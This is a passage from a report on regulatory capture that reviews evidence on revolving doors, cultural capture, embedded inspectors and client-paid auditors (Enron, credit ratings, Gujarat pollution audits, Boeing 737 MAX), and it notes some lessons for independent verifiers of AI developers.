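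McCarty's result is also mathematical. The dependence it assumes is easy to observe in fields such as finance, but a researcher would need to know what a fully informed regulator would have done to confirm the predicted bias. Wagner's account has firmer support, because the law requires agencies to consider every comment and the submissions are on record. But a firm that dominates the record has not necessarily changed the rule, and Wagner writes only that outcomes "risk becoming skewed" towards the dominant group. Her article also concentrates on the EPA, and she cites only signs of a similar problem in securities, telecommunications and utilities.

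## Revolving doors and shared outlook: what the evidence shows

Agencies can hire people from an industry to understand it better, and companies hire from agencies because former officials know the rules and the people who apply them. This movement of staff is called the revolving door. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (Asaf Eckstein et al., CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies had previously worked in government. More than a third of the 495 had joined their company within two years of leaving government, but only 128 had stayed in the sector they dealt with as officials.

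Researchers disagree about how the hope of a later private-sector job affects officials while they are still in government. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) sets out two opposed predictions. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, officials go easy on firms to please a future employer, so the revolving door weakens oversight. Under the human capital hypothesis, employers pay for skill and knowledge of the rules, so officials have a reason to enforce the rules strictly, both to build their skill and to show it to employers.

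Suppose an inspector finds a fault that will cost a factory $10 million to repair. Ignoring the fault improves her chances of a job there if the owner wants friends in the agency, but reporting it improves her chances if the owner wants someone who can find faults before the agency does.

Regulators can also be too strict. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) describes a "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, in which officials favour complicated rules because firms will later pay for help with them.

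### Government lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan and colleagues studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for private law firms, which may defend clients against the SEC. The study measured toughness by the damages collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

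In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who later joined law firms collected more than their colleagues did. Their cases were neither more nor less likely to lead to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The results were clearest for lawyers who joined firms that specialised in SEC cases. Moving from the middle of the range of specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, and with increases of about 7 per cent in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of leniency, as lawyers who went to these specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington or if their future employer already had many former SEC staff.

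The study could not include cases that the SEC never brought. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. A lawyer who wanted to favour a future employer might well do so at that stage, when nobody outside the agency would notice.

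A newer study, Miller and Curry's *From Prosecutor to Partner* (2026), covers more of this early stage. It followed 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled 1,588 corporate cases from 2001 to mid-2025. Miller and Curry counted an outcome as lenient if the prosecutor dropped the case, declined to bring it, or agreed to forgo or postpone prosecution. The chance of such an outcome was 37 per cent if the prosecutor later went into private practice and 30 per cent otherwise. The extra leniency was mainly in agreements not to prosecute, and it was clearest where a large law firm defended the company. Fines were also about $28,500 smaller.

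The difference in timing may explain part of the contrast with the SEC, since deHaan and colleagues studied only cases in which the agency had already filed charges. It cannot explain why future law-firm employees obtained larger payments in one study and smaller ones in the other. Prosecutors' offices do not assign cases at random, so some prosecutors may have had weaker cases. Miller and Curry controlled for the district, the area of law and several features of the company and the prosecutor, but do not claim to have proved that career plans caused the leniency.

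Lucca and colleagues studied bank regulation using less detailed evidence but a much larger sample. They collected about 34,000 career histories from a professional networking site, covering people who had worked for American federal and state bank regulators. More workers left these agencies for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should leave if banks reward leniency with jobs. More people also joined the agencies during strict enforcement, as the schooling hypothesis predicts.

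This result is weak evidence against favouritism, because banks may need more staff who understand the rules whenever enforcement tightens. The researchers could not match individual regulators' decisions to the banks that later hired them, and they acknowledge that distortions could exist at that level. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to their industry, on the day they announced that they had hired a former regulator. Investors might have valued the person's expertise or connections, so the rise does not show whether favouritism occurred.

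### Patent examiners and credit analysts

The US patent office offers a much better test, because researchers can see which official made each decision. Patent examiners decide how much protection an invention deserves, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to those examiners' later employers. Their model of an examiner's decision is, in simplified form:

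protection granted = θ × desire to work for the firm + merits of the application

If θ is above zero, a patent examiner's desire for a job changes the decision, which Tabakovic and Wollmann treat as capture. θ is hard to measure because a firm with excellent clients may both submit better applications and be a more attractive place to work. Examiners who later join that firm would then grant it more patents even if θ were zero.

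They dealt with this by comparing how the same examiner treated different firms, allowing for each firm's usual success rate. The office also allocates applications almost at random within specialised units, so an examiner could not pick the easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners still granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often, compared with an average grant rate of 63 per cent.

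Several further results make an innocent explanation less likely:

- Examiners were also about 5 points more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work.
- The favouritism was stronger in years when law firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, which was where they tended to look for jobs. Those who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
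- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that the inventions were of lower quality.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job can bias an official, but it does not show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that an unspoken understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same figures.

Similar favouritism occurs at credit rating agencies, private companies that grade the risk of bonds. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies they later joined but not of other companies they rated. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, at about a tenth of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

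Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, looked at accuracy as well as favouritism. She followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave to complex securities between 2000 and 2009. She measured each analyst's mistakes by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 per cent more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank whose securities Moody's rated.

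Accurate analysts might have been more able, so Kempf also examined how the same analyst's accuracy changed when the chance of such a job rose. It improved by 38 to 44 per cent for a one-standard-deviation increase in that chance. Yet rating a particular bank's securities generously also made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, although general optimism did not help.

### Why the studies disagree

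Kempf's results suggest that both hypotheses can be true of the same people. An analyst can work harder on every rating to impress the whole industry and still favour the one bank she hopes to join. A study that compares average strictness, as the SEC study mostly did, may therefore find that the revolving door improves the work, while one that matches officials to particular employers is more likely to find favouritism. Testing AI verifiers this way would require comparing how the same evaluator treated different developers, including any that later offered the evaluator a job.

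It also matters who the future employer is. SEC lawyers usually join the law firms that represent defendants, not the defendants themselves. An opponent who wins large damages may impress such a firm, which can then sell that lawyer's skill to clients. By contrast, a patent law firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its application, as does a company when an analyst raises its rating.

Officials also differ in how much they can decide alone and in who sees the result. A patent examiner's supervisor has to approve each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp, because supervisors are busy and have an incentive to keep output high. The examiner's name appears prominently on the cover sheet sent to the law firm. An examiner can therefore easily do a firm a favour, and the firm can see who did it. An SEC case in court is more public, so a lawyer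 who settles for too little may damage their reputation with other employers.

These explanations fit the results, but no study has varied discretion, publicity and the type of employer separately. The prosecutors are also harder to explain, because they appear more lenient even though, like the SEC lawyers, they go on to firms that defend their former opponents. Miller and Curry point out that supervisors depend on the prosecutor's own account of a company's cooperation, so a prosecutor can be lenient even when a superior has to approve the agreement.

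### Cultural capture

An official may also favour an industry without hoping for a job in it. In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–08, American regulators let banks expand into new businesses and hold less capital against some risks. Many of them believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper and more widely available. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asks why regulators found the industry's arguments so convincing when others disputed them at the time.

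His answer is cultural capture, in which an overseer adopts an industry's outlook through shared background, status and contact. No one has to offer a favour, and the official may sincerely be trying to serve the public. Kwak describes three channels, which can overlap:

- **Identity:** officials trust people they see as members of their own group.
- **Status:** officials defer to people they regard as more successful, wealthier or cleverer.
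- **Relationships:** officials are more receptive to people they know socially.

Psychologists and economists have found the first two effects even where the groups or ranks mean nothing. In one experiment, people gave more money to members of their own group although the researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily. In another, researchers named some participants "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz but actually almost at random, and other players then offered them more money. A study in a more realistic setting found that Swiss trainee officers trusted members of their own platoon more, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

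Bank regulators had several reasons to identify with bankers. Many moved between the two professions. Before 2010, no federal agency had consumer protection as its main purpose, so few people became bank regulators to protect borrowers. When staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, a company executive mistook a man from the bank's regulator for one of them. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already care about the environment.

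Evidence on relationships comes from stock analysts, who advise investors but have no regulatory powers. Michael Clement and James Westphal surveyed analysts from 2000 to 2003, and 63 per cent said they had received favours from company executives. According to UT News' *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (2007), analysts who had received at least two favours were half as likely to downgrade a company after poor results as those who had received none. Executives may have chosen to help analysts who already liked the company, so the favours may not explain the whole difference.

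*Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) comes closest to testing Kwak's identity channel inside a regulator. It examines more than 19,000 reviews of companies' financial statements by SEC accountants, many of whom had come from the four accounting firms that audit most large American companies. It tests whether reviewers were less demanding when their former employer had audited the statements.

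*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports how often SEC review teams caught errors in statements that companies later had to correct. Teams with a member from the company's audit firm caught the error 16 to 19 per cent of the time, depending on team size, compared with 32 per cent for other teams. The 2024 working paper gave a smaller estimate, with connected teams about 30 per cent less likely to find an error. Connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the accounting and accepted companies' answers more readily.

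One of the researchers writes in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* (McCombs School of Business) that the reviewers had no personal or financial stake in the companies. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC and then weakened, which would fit an old professional identity giving way to a new one. But some reviewers may have hoped to return to their old firm, and the effect could also have weakened as that hope faded. deHaan and colleagues found no comparable effect among SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms, although that part of their sample was small.

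Cultural capture is even harder to prove than an exchange of favours, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. It also may not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry to have acted deliberately. Kwak accepts both points but argues that a system designed only to prevent bribery would leave officials exposed to other kinds of influence. The SEC review study supports that argument more strongly than the laboratory experiments do.

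### Inspectors with a desk inside the firm

Cultural capture should be easiest where officials work every day among the people they oversee. American law provides for this in banking and nuclear power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both as precedents for placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, as the research group METR did at Anthropic in 2026.

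After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve, which supervises many of the largest American banks, commissioned a review of its own failures. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, led the review and reported in 2009. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, that staff were afraid to speak up, and that the search for consensus weakened supervisors' findings. His report recommended hiring people who would challenge the banks and encouraging them to disagree with their superiors.

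Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations with colleagues and supervisors, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady", yet his team did little to challenge it. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and denied that her findings were the reason.

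Both episodes are consistent with cultural capture, but neither isolates the effect of working inside a bank. Beim found that the New York Fed's hierarchy discouraged dissent, which could have made examiners timid wherever they worked. The recordings cover one team over a few months, and her superiors may have sincerely thought the evidence did not support her conclusion.

Nuclear inspectors have unusually strong rights of access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and it may not warn staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to. Because these inspectors do not have to negotiate for access, they have less reason to stay on good terms with the operator than an overseer who could lose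 access.

Resident inspectors can have constant access to a plant and still not understand what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had known of some warning signs, such as clogged filters, but had not traced them to the corrosion. A few months earlier, NRC officials had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that they did so largely to reduce the operator's financial losses, but the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. These officials worked at headquarters, so regulators who are far from a plant can be lenient too.

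### Cooling-off periods, rotation and outside review

The usual remedy for the revolving door is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for firms they oversaw or may not contact their old agency. A 2004 law requires senior American bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if someone from its audit team becomes the company's chief executive or chief financial officer.

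Some revolving-door rules restrict only certain activities. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for one year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* explains that he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) shows how officials avoid restrictions on what they can do after leaving government. Senior American federal employees may not contact their former agency on official matters for a year after they leave, but the rule applies only to people whose basic salary reaches a threshold. Using employment records of 22 million federal workers, the researchers found 35 agencies where unusually many salaries were just below the threshold. They estimate that 31 per cent of regulators at these agencies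 were holding down their pay, at an average cost of $11,000, partly by giving up promotions. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

The officials' behaviour shows that they value the option to leave and that the restriction reduces its value. It is less certain that the restriction makes them stricter. Agencies where salaries clustered issued fewer and less costly rules, but they may have differed from other agencies in ways the researchers could not measure. In the researchers' model, abolishing the restriction would increase leniency by only 1.3 per cent and recruitment by 0.1 per cent. A longer ban would further discourage leniency among the officials it covers, but it would also give more officials a reason to stay below the threshold.

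Kempf's findings support a narrow restriction. Barring analysts from joining a bank whose securities they recently rated would target the favouritism and leave most of the incentive to rate accurately in place, whereas a ban on all investment banking jobs would remove much of that incentive. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that broad restrictions could discourage talented people from joining an agency.

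Cooling-off periods can also apply to people entering an agency. The SEC seems to keep new accountants away from their former firm's clients at first. New accountants had a 3 per cent chance of being assigned to one of these clients in their first year and a 25 per cent chance in their second. Since the bias lasts for at least three years, one year is too short. Extending the period would be difficult because 76 per cent of the reviewers had a connection to one of the four firms, and a small staff has to cover all the companies.

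Rotation instead addresses the relationships that officials form after they start work. The NRC has long limited a resident inspector's posting at one plant to seven years, and American auditing rules require the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five. Credit analysts' ratings become more optimistic and less accurate the longer they cover the same firm, which gives these limits some indirect support. But new inspectors depend more on the plant's staff for explanations while they learn how the plant works. To judge whether seven years is the right limit, researchers could compare the problems that inspectors find early and late in a posting with those that visiting teams find at the same plants.

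Review by people based elsewhere can catch an inspector's mistakes without moving the inspector to another post. At Moody's, the separate team that corrected ratings had not assigned them, so it had no earlier judgement to defend. The Federal Reserve set up a committee in 2010 to coordinate supervision of the largest banks, so that the officials closest to a bank no longer judged it alone. Reviewers need time and their own access to the evidence. The patent office's supervisors have little time, and a prosecutor's superiors see the case largely as the prosecutor presents it.

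## Private inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

Under the client-pays model, a private inspector who annoys a firm may lose its business, because the firm can hire someone else the next year. A government inspector would still get paid. The model is common in company accounting, credit ratings, food safety and carbon offsets. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market in which the audited firm did not hire its auditor directly.

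When firms choose their inspectors, oversight can weaken without any inspector changing their behaviour. Suppose ten inspectors all report honestly, but two are more lenient by temperament. Factories that fail with a strict inspector switch to one of the lenient two, who hire more staff while the strict ones lose business. After a few years most reports are lenient, although nobody has offered a bribe or altered a judgement. Other inspectors may then notice what customers want and relax their own standards. Firms deliberately choose lenient inspectors, so this process can meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

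### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide losses and debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was supposed to tell investors whether the company's accounts were sound. U.S. Senate investigators found that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including about $25 million for auditing and related work and about $27 million for consulting.

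Andersen's consultants helped design some of the deals that its auditors then had to judge. Among them were the Raptors, four entities that Enron used to keep falls in the value of its investments out of its reported profits. A company can pay an outsider to bear such losses. The Raptors were supposed to be that outsider, but they had almost nothing to pay with except Enron's own shares and rights to its shares. A partnership called LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor and got about $40 million back within six months. When Enron closed the Raptors in 2001, it recorded a loss of about $710 million. It also had to reduce its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, because Andersen had decided that the accounting method it had recommended broke the rules.

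Andersen had known of some of the dangers. At a meeting in February 2001, its staff discussed how much Enron's chief financial officer was earning from a partnership that did business with the company. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, judged the risks manageable and kept the client. The next month, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron audit at Enron's request. Enron's directors told the Senate investigators that Andersen had never told them of its concerns. None of the audit committee members the investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen directly.

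In Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), Andersen said it had audited Enron rigorously. It admitted one error of judgement and said that Enron had withheld information about another partnership. Its chief executive denied that large fees had made the firm less vigilant, CFO reported. But the report of Enron's internal investigation, quoted in CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), concluded that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional responsibilities.

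The removal of Bass is the clearest sign that Enron's business with Andersen gave it power over the audit, since Enron asked for a different overseer and got one. It is harder to show that fees caused each of Andersen's mistakes. Its auditors may also have been reluctant to criticise their own colleagues' designs, a reluctance they could have felt even if the consulting had earned very little.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit. It also put auditors under a new oversight board, a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The SEC had proposed its own board that June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron*. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change their audit firm regularly, but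 Congress declined. Only the lead partner has to rotate, so a company can keep the same firm indefinitely.

A ban on consulting would have cut what Andersen stood to lose at Enron from $52 million to $25 million, but that $25 million would still have depended on the client's goodwill. The oversight board probably matters more, because it can punish an auditor and does not need the client's business. It is hard to measure how much either change improved audits, because the law covered listed companies in general and left no similar group of American companies under the old rules for comparison. Eleven years later, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in accounting or elsewhere, that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives.

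### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) usually earn their fees from the banks whose bonds they rate. Before the financial crisis, much of this business came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools many loans or bonds and divides the income from them into layers called tranches. The safest tranche is paid first and can receive the top rating, AAA. Investors accept a lower return on AAA securities, so a bank gains from making the AAA tranche as large as possible.

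A bank can get an inflated rating by shopping among agencies. Suppose a $1 billion pool can safely support a $750 million AAA tranche. Three honest agencies estimate the figure at $700 million, $750 million and $800 million, and the bank hires the third. Investors then buy $50 million of securities that do not deserve the rating, even though the three estimates were right on average. An agency may also raise its estimate to avoid losing the bank's business, which economists call catering.

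Many ratings turned out to be badly wrong. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counted more than 2,000 downgrades of such complex securities in November 2007 alone. Agencies cut 500 tranches by more than ten steps on the rating scale, and more than 11,000 of the downgrades during the crisis affected AAA securities.

If banks shopped for ratings, tranches with only one rating should have done worse, because the bank could have hidden less favourable opinions. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that these tranches were more likely to be downgraded, especially if the rating came from S&P. But more than 80 per cent of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping of this kind cannot explain most of the collapse. Benmelech and Dlugosz also blamed statistical models that did not allow for a weak economy causing many borrowers to default at once.

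By contrast, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what shopping alone would produce. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency tended to raise its ratings above what its own model supported. Securities with these adjustments were later downgraded. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because one counted downgrades across all tranches and the other defaults among those rated AAA.

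In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. One agency's own adjustments made its ratings less accurate than the direct results of its model, even though the model was poor.

Duflo and colleagues describe a more direct test of the effect of payment, in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Bond issuers paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Together, these studies are good evidence that commercial pressure inflated ratings, but they support catering better than shopping as the main mechanism.

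The distinction affects which remedy would work. In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. An agency can then earn a fee even if the bank rejects its opinion. A strict agency therefore loses less money when banks shop for ratings, but it still has a reason to cater to a bank, which can take its next deal elsewhere.

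### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on the client-pays model comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1995 farmers there went to court over waste in an irrigation canal (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). The High Court then ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board.

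The rules already included safeguards. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw an auditor's licence for false reports. Yet plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper sampling at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

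Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- **Assignment:** the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
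- **Re-checks:** staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors at these plants had reported 93 per cent of readings for dust from boiler chimneys as within the legal limit, including 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

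The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the re-checks found that the plants' true emissions did not. This ruled out another explanation for the cluster, that the industry had captured the regulator and obtained a limit it could easily meet. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant complying.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. Some false reporting remained. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

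About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28 per cent fall in air and water pollutants without separating the two. Part of the gap came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

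The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions but often remained above the legal limits, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. These plants risked the most from accurate reports, because the pollution board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution here because the board was already willing to punish the worst offenders.

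The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative because they depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

### What each part of the trial contributed

The trial had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so its main results apply to all four together. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution than the others even in the first year, when there were no bonuses. Assignment, central payment and re-checks therefore had a combined effect, but the trial cannot separate their contributions.

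When bonuses began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules and stayed level at the others. This suggests that bonuses made auditors more accurate. But the researchers also explained the bonus formula by applying it to auditors' first-year readings, which showed them how far those readings had been from the re-checks. Some auditors may have improved because of this feedback, and the data can't separate its effect from that of the bonuses.

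Tentative evidence also suggests that re-checks work without the other changes. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a recent re-check. There is no such evidence for random assignment or central payment on their own.

The extra income from the higher fee cannot by itself have made audit firms honest, because the same firms reported differently under the two systems. The higher fee may still have been necessary, since the lower fee of 24,000 rupees did not cover the cost of sampling.

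Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent readings or take a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could win work by being known as lenient. If auditors were assigned but badly paid, they could not afford to do the job properly. These arguments are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

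The pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but it needed the court's permission and did not start until 2015. It introduced fixed fees and software that assigns auditors at random. In 2019 3ie found that officials were still examining the reports themselves and that nobody was re-checking readings at the plants. The officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of resources or the influence of existing auditors may have been responsible. Gujarat therefore adopted a combination that nobody had tested. Auditors no longer have to please the firms they audit, but without re-checks to detect false readings, they can still save money by not taking samples.

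### Boeing's own employees

In aircraft certification, the inspector can even be an employee of the firm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. As Good Morning America explains, Congress requires the FAA to run a programme that delegates some of this work to manufacturers such as Boeing. Boeing employees check parts of Boeing's design on the government's behalf. An employee who angers the company may lose a career, whereas an auditor with fifty equal clients loses 2 per cent of its income if one leaves.

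The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. According to Good Morning America, congressional investigators concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety and had played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

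*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt "undue pressure" from management, according to the committee.

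Others disagreed that the system had failed. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* describes an expert review that found the process effective. The committee's senior Republican cited the review as proof that certification did not need rebuilding, and the head of the FAA accepted only that it could be improved.

The conflict of interest at Boeing is well documented, but its part in the crashes is less certain. The survey figure does not show that pressure affected a decision about MCAS, and there is no comparison with similar aircraft checked by FAA staff. If Boeing hid the importance of MCAS, it misled the agency, which is not the same as capturing it. But delegation makes such concealment easier, because the people who could expose it work for the manufacturer.

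The committee's chairman wanted more inspectors, with the aerospace industry paying most of the cost. This would not necessarily recreate the client-pays model, because a manufacturer cannot withhold a compulsory charge from an inspector it dislikes. At the end of 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the employees who do the work and forbade managers to interfere with them.

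### When reputation keeps inspectors honest

Defenders of private inspection reply that an inspector depends on its reputation. A report is worth buying only if someone believes it, so an inspector who lies for one client risks losing them all. Suppose an audit firm's business is worth $5 billion and a lenient report would keep a client worth $50 million. If exposure would destroy the business, the expected loss from leniency exceeds the gain whenever the chance of exposure is above 1 per cent.

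Evidence from Gujarat provides some support for this view. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants had chosen under the old rules. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven by a statistically significant amount. But a few seemed accurate and had stayed in business. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 per cent more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few auditors this difference could be due to chance. Plants with the more accurate auditor also faced 22 per cent fewer costly penalties.

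Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to convince the pollution board that they had little to hide, while dirtier plants stayed with lenient ones. If so, honest auditors benefited from their reputation, but this did little to improve reports on the plants that most needed checking.

Concern for its reputation also failed to prevent bad auditing at Andersen, which had a great deal to lose. The firm was going out of business by August 2002, according to a news report cited in the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Its destruction of Enron documents contributed to its downfall, along with its bad auditing. Audit partners may misjudge the chance of exposure, and a partner who works mainly for one client may care more about keeping that client than about the firm's future.

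Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors could not easily tell good credit ratings from bad ones. They paid extra for CDOs with two ratings, even though AAA tranches with two ratings later defaulted more often than those with only one. Regulators in many countries relied on ratings, so an issuer could need one whether or not it was accurate. Duflo and colleagues think that inspectors generally have better incentives in concentrated markets, but that the American experience with a few large rating agencies shows concentration is not enough without oversight.

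Reputation is therefore most useful when the people who rely on a report can soon check whether it was accurate and can stop hiring a bad inspector. Investors who pay for their own ratings can drop a bad rating agency, but they may have to wait years to learn whether a rating was accurate. A regulator can check accuracy by re-inspecting at random, which would give an honest inspector a track record to show.

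### Which remedies have been tested

Some proposals for AI verifiers would copy these remedies. However, governments have adopted several of the remedies without a controlled trial, and the trial in Gujarat tested others only in combination.

| Remedy | Adoption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and fixed central payment | Random assignment and fixed fees in Gujarat, 2015 | Effective in a trial that also included re-checks |
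| Random re-checks | Approved in Gujarat, but not in use by 2019 | Effective as part of the same trial, with tentative evidence of a separate effect |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Used only during the trial | Reports changed when bonuses began, but auditors also received feedback |
| Limits on consulting and a board over auditors | United States, 2002 | No controlled trial |
| Upfront payment for ratings | New York agreement, 2008 | No controlled trial |
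| Limit on years with the same client | Gujarat's original rules | No separate test, but false reports were common despite the limit |
| Protection for employees who certify aircraft | United States, 2020 | No controlled trial |

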